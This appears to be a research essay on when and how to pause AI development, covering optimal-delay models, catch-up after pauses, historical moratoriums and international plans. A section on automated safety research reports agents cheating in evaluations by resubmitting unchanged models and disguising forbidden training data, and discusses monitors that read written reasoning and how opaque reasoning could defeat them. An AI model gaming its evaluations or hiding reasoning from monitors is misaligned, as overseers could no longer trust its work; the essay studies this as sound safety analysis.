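Caring less about the distant future can lengthen the best delay. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, discounting the future by 3 percent a year lengthens the best delay from 8.8 to about 15 years. But giving extra weight to the interests of old and sick people favours an earlier launch, because they have less time to wait.

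Even by this standard, delay at the start of takeoff looks worthwhile in Gan's scenario. A month's delay exposes the average person to about a 0.2 percent chance of dying before the benefits arrive, but it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 2.9 percentage points. If the risk at full speed is only 10 percent, the delay is still worthwhile as long as safety research is at least a quarter as productive as Gan assumes. Bostrom's argument is strongest when AI risk is low or when the proposed delay lasts decades.

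The argument is also much weaker if future generations count. Bostrom sets this impersonal standard aside in the paper, but he notes that his 2003 work showed very long delays could be justified if they lowered existential risk. Extinction would prevent all future lives, whereas a delay would only postpone them. Suppose the launch risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent of its current value each year, and other causes carry a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait about 64 years, until the launch risk is 2 percent, while someone who cares only about the life expectancy of people alive now should launch after about nine years, at a risk of 32 percent.

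Bostrom's single-phase model assumes that safety research makes the same proportional progress every year, so it cannot show whether delay is better early or late. His later model, in which progress speeds up once AGI exists, supports a late pause.

### How a badly run pause can backfire

These calculations assume that people can choose the launch date. Bostrom warns that, in practice, attempts to change it could do more harm than good. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and leave people less willing to pause again when it matters. Calls for a pause could have the same effect if nobody listens and no disaster follows. Badly designed rules could take up researchers' time with paperwork without reducing the real dangers.

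A pause could also change who develops AI. Work might continue in secret or move to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift development from civilian companies to the military, with less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. A campaign for a pause might draw attention to how valuable AI is, leading countries to compete harder. Even an international agreement could lead to cheating, or to conflict over accusations of cheating.

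Bostrom also lists political and economic dangers. A recession could make people more hostile to one another, and campaigns for a pause could become violent or provoke AI companies into organising against safety advocates. Enforcing a pause might require powerful controls that make society more totalitarian. During the pause, people would remain exposed to dangers that better AI could have reduced. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards.

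Bostrom gives no probabilities, so his list does not show that pauses do harm on average. He also mentions possible benefits, such as more funding for safety research even if a campaign for a pause fails. Many of the dangers depend on who imposes the pause. A leading company that pauses by using its own lead does not need a large enforcement system, and its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A worldwide ban could last much longer, which makes it more useful if safety research is slow but harder to end if it proves unnecessary.

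### A pause that never ends

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that laws with no fixed end date would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments might deliberately pass an indefinite ban, extend a temporary one, or regulate AI so strictly that nobody could build it.

Past moratoriums have varied in how long they lasted. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. But a 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to a treaty in 1963, and bans on human cloning remain in force in many countries. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany ordered a three-month suspension at some of its nuclear plants, which became part of a plan to close them all.

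Barnett expects an AI pause to last by default if developers have to prove that their models are safe, because a model might hide its intentions even under close examination. He doubts that anyone could meet this standard within decades. Governments might also fear that lifting the pause could lead to sudden progress, and this fear would grow the longer they waited.

Bostrom suggests another way a pause might never end. The people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and when those decades have passed, a new group with the same preference will be in charge. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless one country or an international body controlled the timing.

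Barnett also objects to the enforcement a long ban would require. As training gets cheaper, enforcement would have to reach ever smaller developers, and any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich. He concludes that a ban lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, whose effects on institutions and culture might outlast it.

These objections are in tension, because a ban that is hard to enforce is less likely to become permanent by accident. Both problems could still occur together if cooperative countries kept a ban that others ignored. Advocates can reduce the risk of a permanent ban by setting conditions for resuming development in advance, as MIRI's draft agreement does. But if those conditions include a scientific consensus that alignment methods will work on superintelligence, Barnett could reasonably doubt that anyone will ever meet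 them.

The disagreement also depends on how dangerous AI is. Barnett accepts that a global police state would be better than an AI catastrophe if one were clearly imminent. In 2023 he thought the evidence fell far short of showing this, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand and act on ordinary human morality. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, which makes GPT-4's good behaviour less reassuring but does not show that catastrophe is imminent.

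Counting future generations makes a long delay easier to justify, but Barnett questions the assumptions behind that argument. The argument treats people alive today as replaceable and gives benefits in the distant future as much weight as benefits now. It also assumes that a civilisation which waits a very long time will still create a future we would value. If human values are fragile enough for AI to destroy them, he argues, thousands of years of cultural and biological evolution might destroy them too. A permanent ban would be a serious loss both for people alive today and for future generations, who would all miss whatever safe superintelligence could have given them.

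## Does safety research become more productive as AI improves?

For people who think delay can lower the risk, the choice between early and late delay depends mainly on how fast the safety yield rises as AI improves and how much knowledge gained early still protects people from later models (transfer). A rising yield favors late delay. Poor transfer does too, because knowledge gained late has less time to go out of date.

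### The same pause at two dates

Gan's basic version assumes a constant yield and full transfer, but the paper also compares pauses when the yield can rise and knowledge can lose value as capability grows. With half transfer, half of what researchers know when AI reaches the Automated Coder level still protects people from top-expert-dominating AI, and about 71 percent still works at the midpoint in capability between the two.

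Gan's Proposition 5 compares an earlier and a later pause of the same length, with the same share of compute for safety research and the same development path afterwards. The later pause leaves less total hazard if and only if:

extra protection after the later date > protection missed between the two dates + extra danger during the pause

Pausing later rather than earlier adds protection because research is more productive and the resulting knowledge has less time to lose its value. But it gives up the protection the earlier pause would have provided before the later one began, and it adds danger because the wait happens with a stronger model.

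Gan applied this to a twelve-month pause in which the company moves its compute from capability research to safety. The risk without a pause is 75 percent in every row, and the last two columns show how many percentage points the risk falls.

| Yield at the end of takeoff | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best month |
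|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when the yield triples and half of the early knowledge fades. In that case, a pause in month 9.2 leaves people with about 39 percent more useful knowledge than an immediate pause. By Gan's formulas, this removes an extra 0.137 of hazard. But the company misses 0.069 of protection before the pause and adds 0.024 of hazard by waiting with a more dangerous model. The net gain of 0.044 lowers the risk from 30 to 27 percent.

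Tripling the productivity of safety research is not enough by itself to make a later pause better than an immediate one, partly because most of the increase comes late. Capability rises slowly at first, so research is only about 1.4 times as productive by month 12. A year of intensive safety research at the start also removes 89 percent of all later hazard, so more productive research could remove little more. By month 11, the hazard already incurred exceeds the total that would follow an immediate pause, so a year's pause that starts any later cannot do better, however productive research has become.

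Short pauses leave more hazard than long ones for productive research to remove. With a tripled yield and full transfer, a one-month pause around month 11 leaves a risk of about 68.0 percent, compared with 68.5 percent for one at the start, which is still a small gain. The strongest case for a short late pause assumes research becomes about ten times as fast by month 15, a far steeper rise than any in Gan's table.

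The best time to start a delay also depends on the length of takeoff. If takeoff lasts 36 months, half transfer alone moves the best start to month 21.3, though the gain is only about one percentage point. With a tripled yield as well, the best start is month 26.1, and the risk falls by 50.0 percentage points instead of 43.8.

A company that doesn't know which version is right has more to lose by waiting. If it pauses for a year at the start of an 18-month takeoff, and the yield then triples while half of the knowledge fades, its risk is three percentage points higher than if it had waited. If it waits until month 9.2, and the yield stays constant and all the knowledge carries over, its risk is about 24 percent instead of 15. If these were the only two possibilities, waiting would make sense only if the company were at least three quarters confident in the version that favours it.

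### Growing compute and danger after takeoff

Late delay also reduces risk more if safety research speeds up as compute grows, or if danger continues after takeoff. Gan's simulations show this most clearly for the rule on older models, which acts mainly near the end. The table compares that rule with the one on minimum compute shares, which acts mainly early. Both rules delay development by a year, and the figures are reductions in risk in percentage points.

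| Assumption | Minimum compute shares | Older models for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 58.6 | 6.8 |
| Yield triples | 63.2 | 18.9 |
| Half of early knowledge fades | 47.2 | −0.1 |
| Safety research speeds up with compute | 70.9 | 36.0 |
| Final model stays dangerous after takeoff | 64.3 | 29.8 |

If safety research speeds up with compute, the part that depends on dedicated compute becomes about 2.8 times as fast during takeoff. An early pause also benefits from this speedup, because compute keeps growing while the company waits. If the final model remains dangerous, knowledge gained at the very end can still reduce that danger.

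Reserving compute lowers the risk more in every row, although it also gives safety research five times its usual share. The table therefore shows that late delay can be worthwhile, but not that it is better than early delay.

A limit on monthly hazard can force a company to pause late even when an earlier pause would lower total risk more. Suppose the limit is 0.15, the yield triples and half of the early knowledge fades. A year-long pause then keeps hazard below the limit only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, too little knowledge remains to make the last models safe enough, and by month 15.8 the company has already reached the limit. The best permitted start, month 13.5, lowers total risk by 43.2 points.

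### AI researchers on problems with a score

Experiments in 2026 show that AI can already do some safety research quickly and cheaply. The most detailed is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten known kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs (sycophancy), obeying instructions hidden in data, and exploiting loopholes in a goal (reward hacking).

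For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program then scored it on three to five benchmarks. The agents could not make the model imitate a stronger one, and the researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged its general abilities.

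In all ten cases, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These methods also reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke it.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours proposing methods. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

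This comparison does not measure how much AI speeds up safety research. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well partly by luck. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues say that the comparison is not direct and that researchers at frontier companies might do better with more time and resources.

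Earlier in 2026, Anthropic ran an experiment in which a weak model supervised the training of a stronger one. A score of 0 meant the stronger model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. Two researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. A team of Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) with little human help.

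### What the scores leave out

All three experiments used problems where software could score each attempt. Anthropic concluded from the weak-teacher experiment that automated research on such problems is already practical, and that designing good tests is becoming the main bottleneck. A narrow test is not enough, since the improvement did not generalise when Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark.

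Much of alignment research is harder to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2026) argues that it includes many vague tasks that people are bad at supervising. Even without sabotage, AI could produce a convincing case that a model is safe, with systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. Such research would look fast but wouldn't raise the safety yield, which counts only actual protection.

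The work that people still have to do limits how much the yield can rise. To make safety research three times as fast, AI would have to take over at least two thirds of the work, even if it did its share instantly. Diminishing returns could limit the yield further. If ten times as much research labour had the same effect as ten times as much compute in Gan's model, safety knowledge would grow only about 2.1 times as fast.

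Chen and colleagues add that some dangerous behaviour may appear only when agents work for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe it reliably. Other failures may have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to need one. The productivity of safety research could therefore grow more slowly than that of capability research, where feedback is easier to get. It might even fall late in takeoff if the remaining problems are much harder to test.

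Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a lucky score. A few agents disguised forbidden training data. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the agents did not try very hard to avoid detection. Checking the work of stronger agents may take more effort, which would reduce what people gain from them.

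If the yield has already risen a great deal, that strengthens the case for delaying in 2026 or at the Automated Coder instead of in 2023, but not necessarily the case for delaying late in takeoff. Opus 4.8 agents could do this research before the Automated Coder arrived, so the same help will be available at the start of takeoff. Late delay gains an advantage only from improvements during takeoff, and none of these experiments measures those.

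### How well safety methods carry over

The agents' methods are evidence that safety knowledge can last. Of their methods for reducing sycophancy, 98 percent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a 2023 technique. Of those for reducing power seeking, 95 percent trained the model to prefer some responses over others, mostly with another 2023 technique. In a sycophancy test, removing the review of earlier research lowered the agents' score from 29.4 to 20.7 percent of the possible improvement. This suggests that work on older models still helps with newer ones, though the size of the effect is uncertain because the test compared single runs.

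Chen and colleagues also tried the process on a frontier model, using Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. This version had received some of its alignment training but not most of it. After about 60 hours, the improved Opus model scored 65 percent in the Petri tests, against 72 percent for the released version. The winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples. But the agents had optimised for the same kind of test that measured their success, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive extensive further training. The two models were also very close in general capability, so we can infer little from this result about the much larger changes expected during takeoff.

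The Decoder reported, however, that the gains from the experiment with a weak teacher vanished in production. A method that works on a small research model can therefore fail in a company's real training process, even before anyone invents a new kind of AI.

Anthropic's assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models gives evidence on both sides. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time, and tentatively credited updated training environments. This suggests that safety work can keep helping as models improve, though Anthropic had to keep revising that work. But its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment as severe as what it later found, so the older tests did not protect people well enough from newer models.

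Changes in model design could make more safety knowledge obsolete. Chen and colleagues caught cheating partly by having a monitor read the agents' written reasoning. A monitor would lose much of that evidence if future models reasoned in neuralese instead of text. Existing safety methods could plausibly fail this way, but the experiments above did not test it.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds that current AI might be unusually safe, because models learn a lot about human values from human text. A system that learned from scratch to win strategy games might be much harder to align. Superintelligence is more likely to use the current approach if it arrives soon. A long early delay could therefore make safety research on current AI less applicable to superintelligence if it gave researchers time to find a different approach, especially if governments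 limited compute but not the search for new algorithms.

The evidence supports the view that safety knowledge transfers well between similar models over small steps, but gives much less confidence about large ones. Small losses could also add up. If a tenth of the useful knowledge became obsolete with each new generation of models, about half would be gone after six or seven generations, which would match Gan's half transfer. Even then, a late delay would gain much in an 18-month takeoff only if the yield of safety research rose.

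### Measuring yield and transfer together

To settle the question, researchers would have to repeat the same safety work on several generations of models. For each generation, a team of fixed size, with fixed compute and the best AI help then available, would spend a month trying to find and fix dangerous behaviour. Separate evaluators would plant some of that behaviour without telling the team what they had planted, and the tasks would include long projects and safety judgments that software cannot easily score. If later teams removed a larger share of the danger in a month, safety research would be getting more productive.

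The evaluators would then measure transfer by applying each generation's methods, unchanged, to every later generation, including models with different designs or less readable reasoning, and recording how much protection remained. They would also need to check the results against failures in real use, because a lower failure rate on planted problems does not directly show how much the chance of catastrophe has fallen. With estimates of both yield and transfer, a government could use Gan's inequality to choose between an early and a late pause.

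## How much of a pause is lost to catch-up afterwards

A pause gives researchers more time with current models, but if chips and untried ideas accumulate during it, development may be faster afterwards and leave researchers less time with later models. The case for an early pause therefore depends on how much researchers would learn during it compared with what they would have learned in the time lost later.

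### What keeps growing during a pause

A company needs chips, algorithms, data, money and skilled people to build a stronger model. The terms of a pause mostly determine how many of these keep growing while it lasts. If governments only cap the size of training runs, researchers can still improve algorithms in smaller experiments, and chipmakers keep most of their customers. If governments stop all work on stronger models, most research on algorithms stops, and chips may be the only input that still improves quickly.

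Even a strict pause would leave companies some ways to speed up their later progress. In the simplest version that the AI Futures Project proposes, companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers. The group warns that companies might still generate training data for later use, and that their engineers would keep reducing the compute needed to run models. After the pause, a company could then run more copies of its models as AI researchers on the same chips. Companies would also keep earning money from customers, which they could spend on more chips.

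On the other hand, AI progress leads to more AI progress. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) describes several ways this happens. Better models bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, produce useful data and speed up research directly. A pause weakens all these effects, so a company would probably come out of a year's pause with fewer resources than if it had kept going.

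### Resuming at the old rate or jumping ahead

Stein-Perlman compares two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a company that pauses for a year reaches every later milestone a year late. In the other, the company jumps to where it would have been without the pause, so milestones after the jump aren't delayed. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't say where.

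Suppose someone had done a training run in 2018 as large as GPT-4's. If the result would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, lack of compute was holding developers back, and a stockpile of chips would let them jump ahead. If it would have been much worse, they also needed better methods and more experience, which chips alone cannot supply. A company learns from each large run how to do the next one, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP should go better if the company did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Stein-Perlman considers a complete jump unrealistic for this reason and because of the feedback loops.

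Catch-up also depends on how the pause ends. Companies can use an overhang only if they evade the rules or the government lifts them, and the overhang does the most harm if they can suddenly use all of it. The pause could end suddenly if the law expires on a fixed date, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it because a rival has pulled ahead. AI Impacts therefore advises governments that cap training runs to decide in advance what will follow, such as a cap that rises gradually or safety tests for each large run. Other ways of slowing AI leave little to catch up on. If compute costs more, for example, companies don't accumulate chips they are forbidden to use.

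### A break-even sum

Suppose a company pauses for 12 months at the start of takeoff, and developers then recover half of the delay. Safety researchers gain 12 months with early models but lose 6 months later on. The table shows this gain and loss in ordinary months of research. It also includes a 12-month pause late in takeoff, when AI might make each month of research worth five ordinary months.

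| | Early pause, later months ordinary | Early pause, later months worth five | Late pause, all months worth five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research gained | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| Research lost | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| Net | +6 | −18 | +30 |

The early pause breaks even when a lost month is worth two months of the pause. More generally, if a pause lasts d months, developers recover a share r of it, and each lost month is worth k months of the pause, then:

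net research, in months of the pause = d × (1 − r × k)

A pause breaks even when k is 1 ÷ r. If developers recover a quarter of the delay, the pause does harm only if a lost month is worth more than four months of the pause. If they recover nine tenths, a lost month has to be worth only slightly more than one. A late pause does better because the months it gains are about as valuable as those it loses. But if research were still speeding up, so that the lost months were worth twice as much as the months of the late pause, the late pause would also just break even.

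This sum treats all the lost months as equally valuable, which they may not be. In Gan's scenario, the company's compute quadruples during a year's pause. If the company then returns half of its compute to capability research, as before, a pause at the start of takeoff delays top-expert-dominating AI by only 5.2 months, and the other 6.8 months are lost to catch-up. Just after the pause, research runs twice as fast as it would have at the same capability level without the pause. By the time the company reaches top-expert-dominating AI, it is only 5.2 months behind its old schedule, so it has only 5.2 months of extra chip growth, and research runs about 1.35 times as fast.

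As a result, most of the lost months come from the lower half of the capability range. By Gan's formulas, the upper half takes about 2.1 months instead of 2.9, a loss of 0.8. If each month in the upper half is worth five ordinary months and each month in the lower half is worth one, the company gains the equivalent of 12 ordinary months and loses about 10, so the pause still does some good. For the losses to cancel the gain, each month in the upper half would have to be worth about seven and a half ordinary months.

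A later pause loses less time to catch-up because less development remains to speed up. If the company pauses in month 15, the remaining three months of development take about 1.6 months, and takeoff ends 10.6 months late. This assumes only chips accumulate during the pause. If AI can already do much of the research by then, untried algorithms could also accumulate quickly, unless the rules stop people from using AI to look for them.

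A pause in a single activity may lose nearly all of its effect to catch-up. The AI Futures Project estimates that starting a large training run six weeks late delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days. This implies that developers recover about 95 percent of the lost time, because their other research continues.

### How a pause on software could speed up takeoff

Catch-up might also make takeoff faster than it would have been without a pause. Maxime Riché's *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* shows one way this could happen. In the model, AI capability depends on how much developers spend, how much computation a dollar buys (hardware efficiency) and how much capability they get from each unit of computation (software efficiency). Each has limited room to grow, which developers use up as they advance.

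Takeoff begins at a fixed level of capability, which developers can reach through different combinations of spending, chips and software. If a pause stops software progress while spending and chips continue to grow, developers reach that level with more computation and less efficient software. If they have used a hundred times as much computation as they otherwise would, they still have a hundredfold improvement in software left to make. Riché expects software to improve faster than the other two once AI does the research, because software gains do not require new factories or data centres. The pause would therefore leave more of the fastest kind of progress for the most dangerous period.

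Larger training runs also let a company operate more copies of the finished model, because it can run them on the same computers as soon as training ends. Riché assumes that spending a hundred times as much on training makes both the model and its training data ten times as large. The company can then run ten times as many copies, each of which can work on AI research.

Riché simulates a pause indirectly, by having developers use up their room for extra spending three times as fast before takeoff. This should have similar effects to a pause on software. The maximum speed of takeoff rises from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of equivalent computation a year without the additional copies, and from 24 to 52 with them.

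These figures are illustrative, and Riché says some of the inputs are arbitrary. The model also leaves out the extra time people would have for safety research before takeoff. Its general conclusion is more useful than its numbers: a pause that blocks software progress while chips accumulate is the kind most likely to backfire. By the same logic, limiting chips while software improves slowly would make takeoff less sudden. This supports Davidson's proposal to start with slow software progress and a ban on new chips.

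### Pauses in other technologies

If pausing a technology normally led to overhang, there should be examples outside AI. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for cases where steady growth was interrupted from outside, then followed by rapid growth back towards the old trend. It searched a database with 135 entries, mostly on the cost and production of technologies over time, and 21 case studies of technological progress. After reviewing several hundred graphs, it concluded that there were no examples.

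The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years, but they did not quite reach the old trend, and another long pause followed. Few people had much money to spend on such cars, so the pause may have lasted longer than it would have for an important technology.

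Fibre-optic cables fit the expected shape better, since their capacity stalled and then rose quickly to its old trend. But it stalled because the next generation of cables required three technical changes at once, whereas earlier generations had mostly needed one. Particle accelerators had similar bursts whenever a new design replaced one that had reached its limits. Neither case shows what happens when a government stops a technology and then allows it again.

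Cases with actual restrictions give little sign of catch-up:

- American Prohibition lasted from 1920 to 1933, while industry in general improved and other countries kept making alcohol. AI Impacts could not find good cost data, but people drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.
- The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research gave way to strict guidelines. Regulators later relaxed some of them, but the rules are still tighter than before the moratorium.
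- Nuclear power was getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules raised its cost. Its advocates hope that looser rules would cut prices tenfold, back to their level in the 1960s. They do not expect prices to fall to where the old trend would have taken them by now.

Readers of the study suggested the naval treaties between the world wars as an example of catch-up, since the United States built warships very quickly after they lapsed. But the country was at war by then and would have built many ships anyway, and the available figures on fleet sizes are unreliable.

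AI Impacts concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause. This is reasonable evidence against treating overhang as the default, but it is weaker than a search through hundreds of graphs suggests, because very few of those technologies went through a pause that ended completely while an essential input kept improving. Land speed records did, and they are the only case with catch-up. A reader of the study commented that progress in most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI progress may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause.

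### Why the overhang may be smaller than it looks

The historical study suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. The groups that won a ban are usually still powerful when it is due to end, so governments tend to extend bans or replace them with other restrictions. Investors move their money elsewhere, and a long ban discourages students from entering the field. AI companies are also among the main buyers of advanced chips, so a pause in AI could reduce the money that chipmakers spend on improving them.

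*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a 2023 essay, makes a similar argument about chips, algorithms and supporting infrastructure. Many improvements depend on earlier ones, so developers could not make them all at once when a pause ended. The essay also points out that catch-up would have to be extremely fast to do much harm. If takeoff would have lasted two years even without a pause, researchers lose time with strong models only if companies use up the overhang in less than two years.

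One reader replied with an estimate for a three-year pause. Three generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, would give developers 64 times as much computation for the same money. Better algorithms might multiply that by another 64, for a total of 4,096. If the largest companies also doubled their spending each year, the largest training run after the pause would use the equivalent of about 32,000 times as much computation as the largest before it.

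That sum assumes that the pause hardly affects chips, algorithms or spending. This is plausible for a narrow cap on the largest training runs. People would still want chips to run existing models, and chipmakers' existing commitments would delay the effect of cuts to their research by a few years. The assumption is much less plausible for a broad pause lasting ten years. Catch-up would therefore cancel the largest share of the time gained in short, narrow pauses, which are the ones governments could agree on most easily.

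But a 32,000-fold overhang would take time to produce a 32,000-fold jump, because companies would still have to build the larger systems, learn how to use them and train the new models. Neither side has good evidence on how long that would take.

### When catch-up lowers the risk

Gan finds that catch-up can make a pause safer, even if safety research achieves nothing. A company that moves faster after the pause spends less time with each later dangerous model, so less state hazard accumulates, while total step hazard stays the same.

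Waiting through a useless year-long pause at the very start of takeoff adds 0.028 of hazard, because the first models are fairly safe. Faster progress afterwards removes 0.201, so total hazard falls by 0.173 and the probability of catastrophe drops from 75 to about 70 percent. If the company had resumed at its old pace, the same pause would have raised the probability to about 76 percent.

The saving changes little with the starting date, but the danger of waiting grows quickly. The two are equal for a pause that starts in month 12.8, and a pause that starts any later raises the risk. By Gan's formulas, the risk is about 83 percent after a year-long pause that starts in month 15 and from which nobody learns anything. The result also depends on later models being more dangerous to have around than earlier ones. If state hazard were the same at every level, the pause would only add 5.2 months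 of exposure to it.

All this assumes that doubling the pace of development doubles step hazard per month, so the total step hazard for a given rise in capability stays the same. The AI Futures Project holds that going too quickly is itself dangerous, and haste could plausibly lead people to skip tests or miss warning signs. If doubling the pace instead quadruples step hazard per month, catch-up after an immediate pause adds about 0.29 of step hazard, more than the 0.173 the pause would otherwise remove, and the probability of catastrophe rises to about 78 percent. The pause stops helping once doubling the pace multiplies step hazard per month by slightly more than three. Nobody knows how the danger of a step depends on its speed, so Gan's result gives no strong reason to welcome catch-up.

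If safety research is productive, catch-up does harm in Gan's scenario. A year's pause at the start, with the freed research compute moved into safety, leaves a risk of 15 percent if development then continues at its old pace. A similar pause leaves a risk of 20 percent if the company catches up afterwards. Gan starts that pause in month 1.5, which should make little difference. Faster progress still reduces the time people spend with dangerous models, but it also reduces the time they have for safety research.

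A regulator could prevent this loss by limiting how much compute the company uses for capability research after the pause. Since the company's compute quadruples in a year, it can follow its old path with an eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half. The rest can go to customers or safety research. The danger from overhang therefore depends partly on policy, and it is greatest when the rules collapse altogether, because the government cannot control how companies use the chips they have accumulated.

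### Chips built up under an agreement

The largest proposed overhang comes from the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which lets chips accumulate for years while holding back new algorithms. Davidson's Forethought article calls these chips "dry tinder". Total compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and by another factor of about a hundred by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes AI-driven AI research about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, progress would be 25 times as fast as if companies had raced in 2030, so a year of progress would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, progress would be about 600 times as fast, and a year of progress would take less than a day.

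These figures depend heavily on how much research speeds up with compute. If research speed rises only with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, progress would be 10 times as fast in 2033 and 100 times as fast in 2040. A year of progress would then take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040, leaving people very little time to respond.

Unused algorithms could accumulate as well. Under the plan, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and the participating countries decide which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could start using all the forbidden ones almost immediately. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to attempt a rapid takeoff, and each would have a reason to break the agreement first if it expected another to.

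The plan looks better in a break-even calculation than these speeds suggest. If a takeoff would have lasted a year, an overhang can take away at most a year of later research, however many chips there are. An agreement that lasts from 2030 to 2033 gains 36 months and then loses about 11 and a half, so it does harm only if a lost month is worth more than about three of the months gained. If the agreement lasts until 2040, a lost month would have to be worth more than about ten. The months gained would also be unusually productive, since people would spend many of them working with highly capable AI. But the calculation leaves out the danger of the race itself. If hazard rises faster than speed, compressing a year of development into a day or two could be far worse than losing a year of research.

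Plan A tries to prevent such a race by letting each side destroy the other's chips. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia, close to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending them permission to continue. Davidson doubts that this would be fast enough, because a country might need days to detect a violation and decide how to respond. He doubts even more that leaders would go through with it. Destroying the violator's data centres would mean losing their own, and they would also have to destroy chip factories and much of an economy that by then relied on robots. Meanwhile, the country that broke the agreement could copy its best models and algorithms elsewhere. A smaller stockpile of idle chips makes an agreement less tempting to break, so even people who think a race today would be disastrous have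 a reason to prefer fewer idle chips.

### What would settle it

*The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* lists the effect of stockpiled chips among the open questions about slowing AI. A company could answer part of this question by training a model with its methods from two years ago and its current compute, then comparing it with its newest model. If the two were almost equally capable, chips would account for most of the progress, and a company would probably catch up quickly after a pause. A large gap would mean that methods and experience mattered more, so a pause that stopped research on algorithms would lose less to catch-up.

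Companies could also give similar research teams different amounts of compute and measure how much faster the teams with more compute progressed. This would help show whether the speed of progress rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's estimate, or more steeply, as in the AI Futures Project's. Chipmakers' orders and investment plans after a government announced a pause would show whether hardware progress was likely to slow too.

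The link between speed and danger is harder to measure. Evaluators could count the serious problems that developers discovered only after release, and compare models released after short intervals with those released after long ones. If the quicker releases had more such problems for the same gain in capability, step hazard would probably be rising faster than speed. The models compared would need similar abilities, since stronger models may have more problems however slowly companies build them.

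## How much delay a rival's progress allows

A company or country that slows down alone can delay only until a rival catches up without losing its lead. How long that takes depends on how far behind the rival is, how much the rival relies on copying the leader, and whether one company slows down or a whole country does.

### Dividing a small budget

In the strongest version of the case for late delay, safety research runs at ten times its ordinary speed by month 15 of an 18-month takeoff. By Gan's formulas, a company with a four-month lead could then cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 35 percent by using the whole lead to pause in month 15. If it used the lead to pause at the start of takeoff, when research runs at its ordinary speed, the risk would be 63 percent.

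With an eight-month lead, however, splitting the delay is better than using it all at once. Using all eight months at the start leaves a risk of 51 percent, and using them all in month 15 leaves 33 percent, but using four months at each point leaves 27 percent. Research is so fast by month 15 that a four-month delay then lets people remove about 97 percent of the hazard still ahead. Most of the remaining risk comes from the first 15 months of takeoff, which only an earlier delay can reduce. On these assumptions, a company should save up to about four months of its lead for late in takeoff and use the rest at the start. If early knowledge loses much of its value, the company should save more.

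### Four plans and the time each allows

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts scenarios by how much political support safety has, since this largely determines how much time people have.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, without such an agreement | 1 to 3 years |
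| C | A leading company that is willing to use its lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that is otherwise racing | Almost none |

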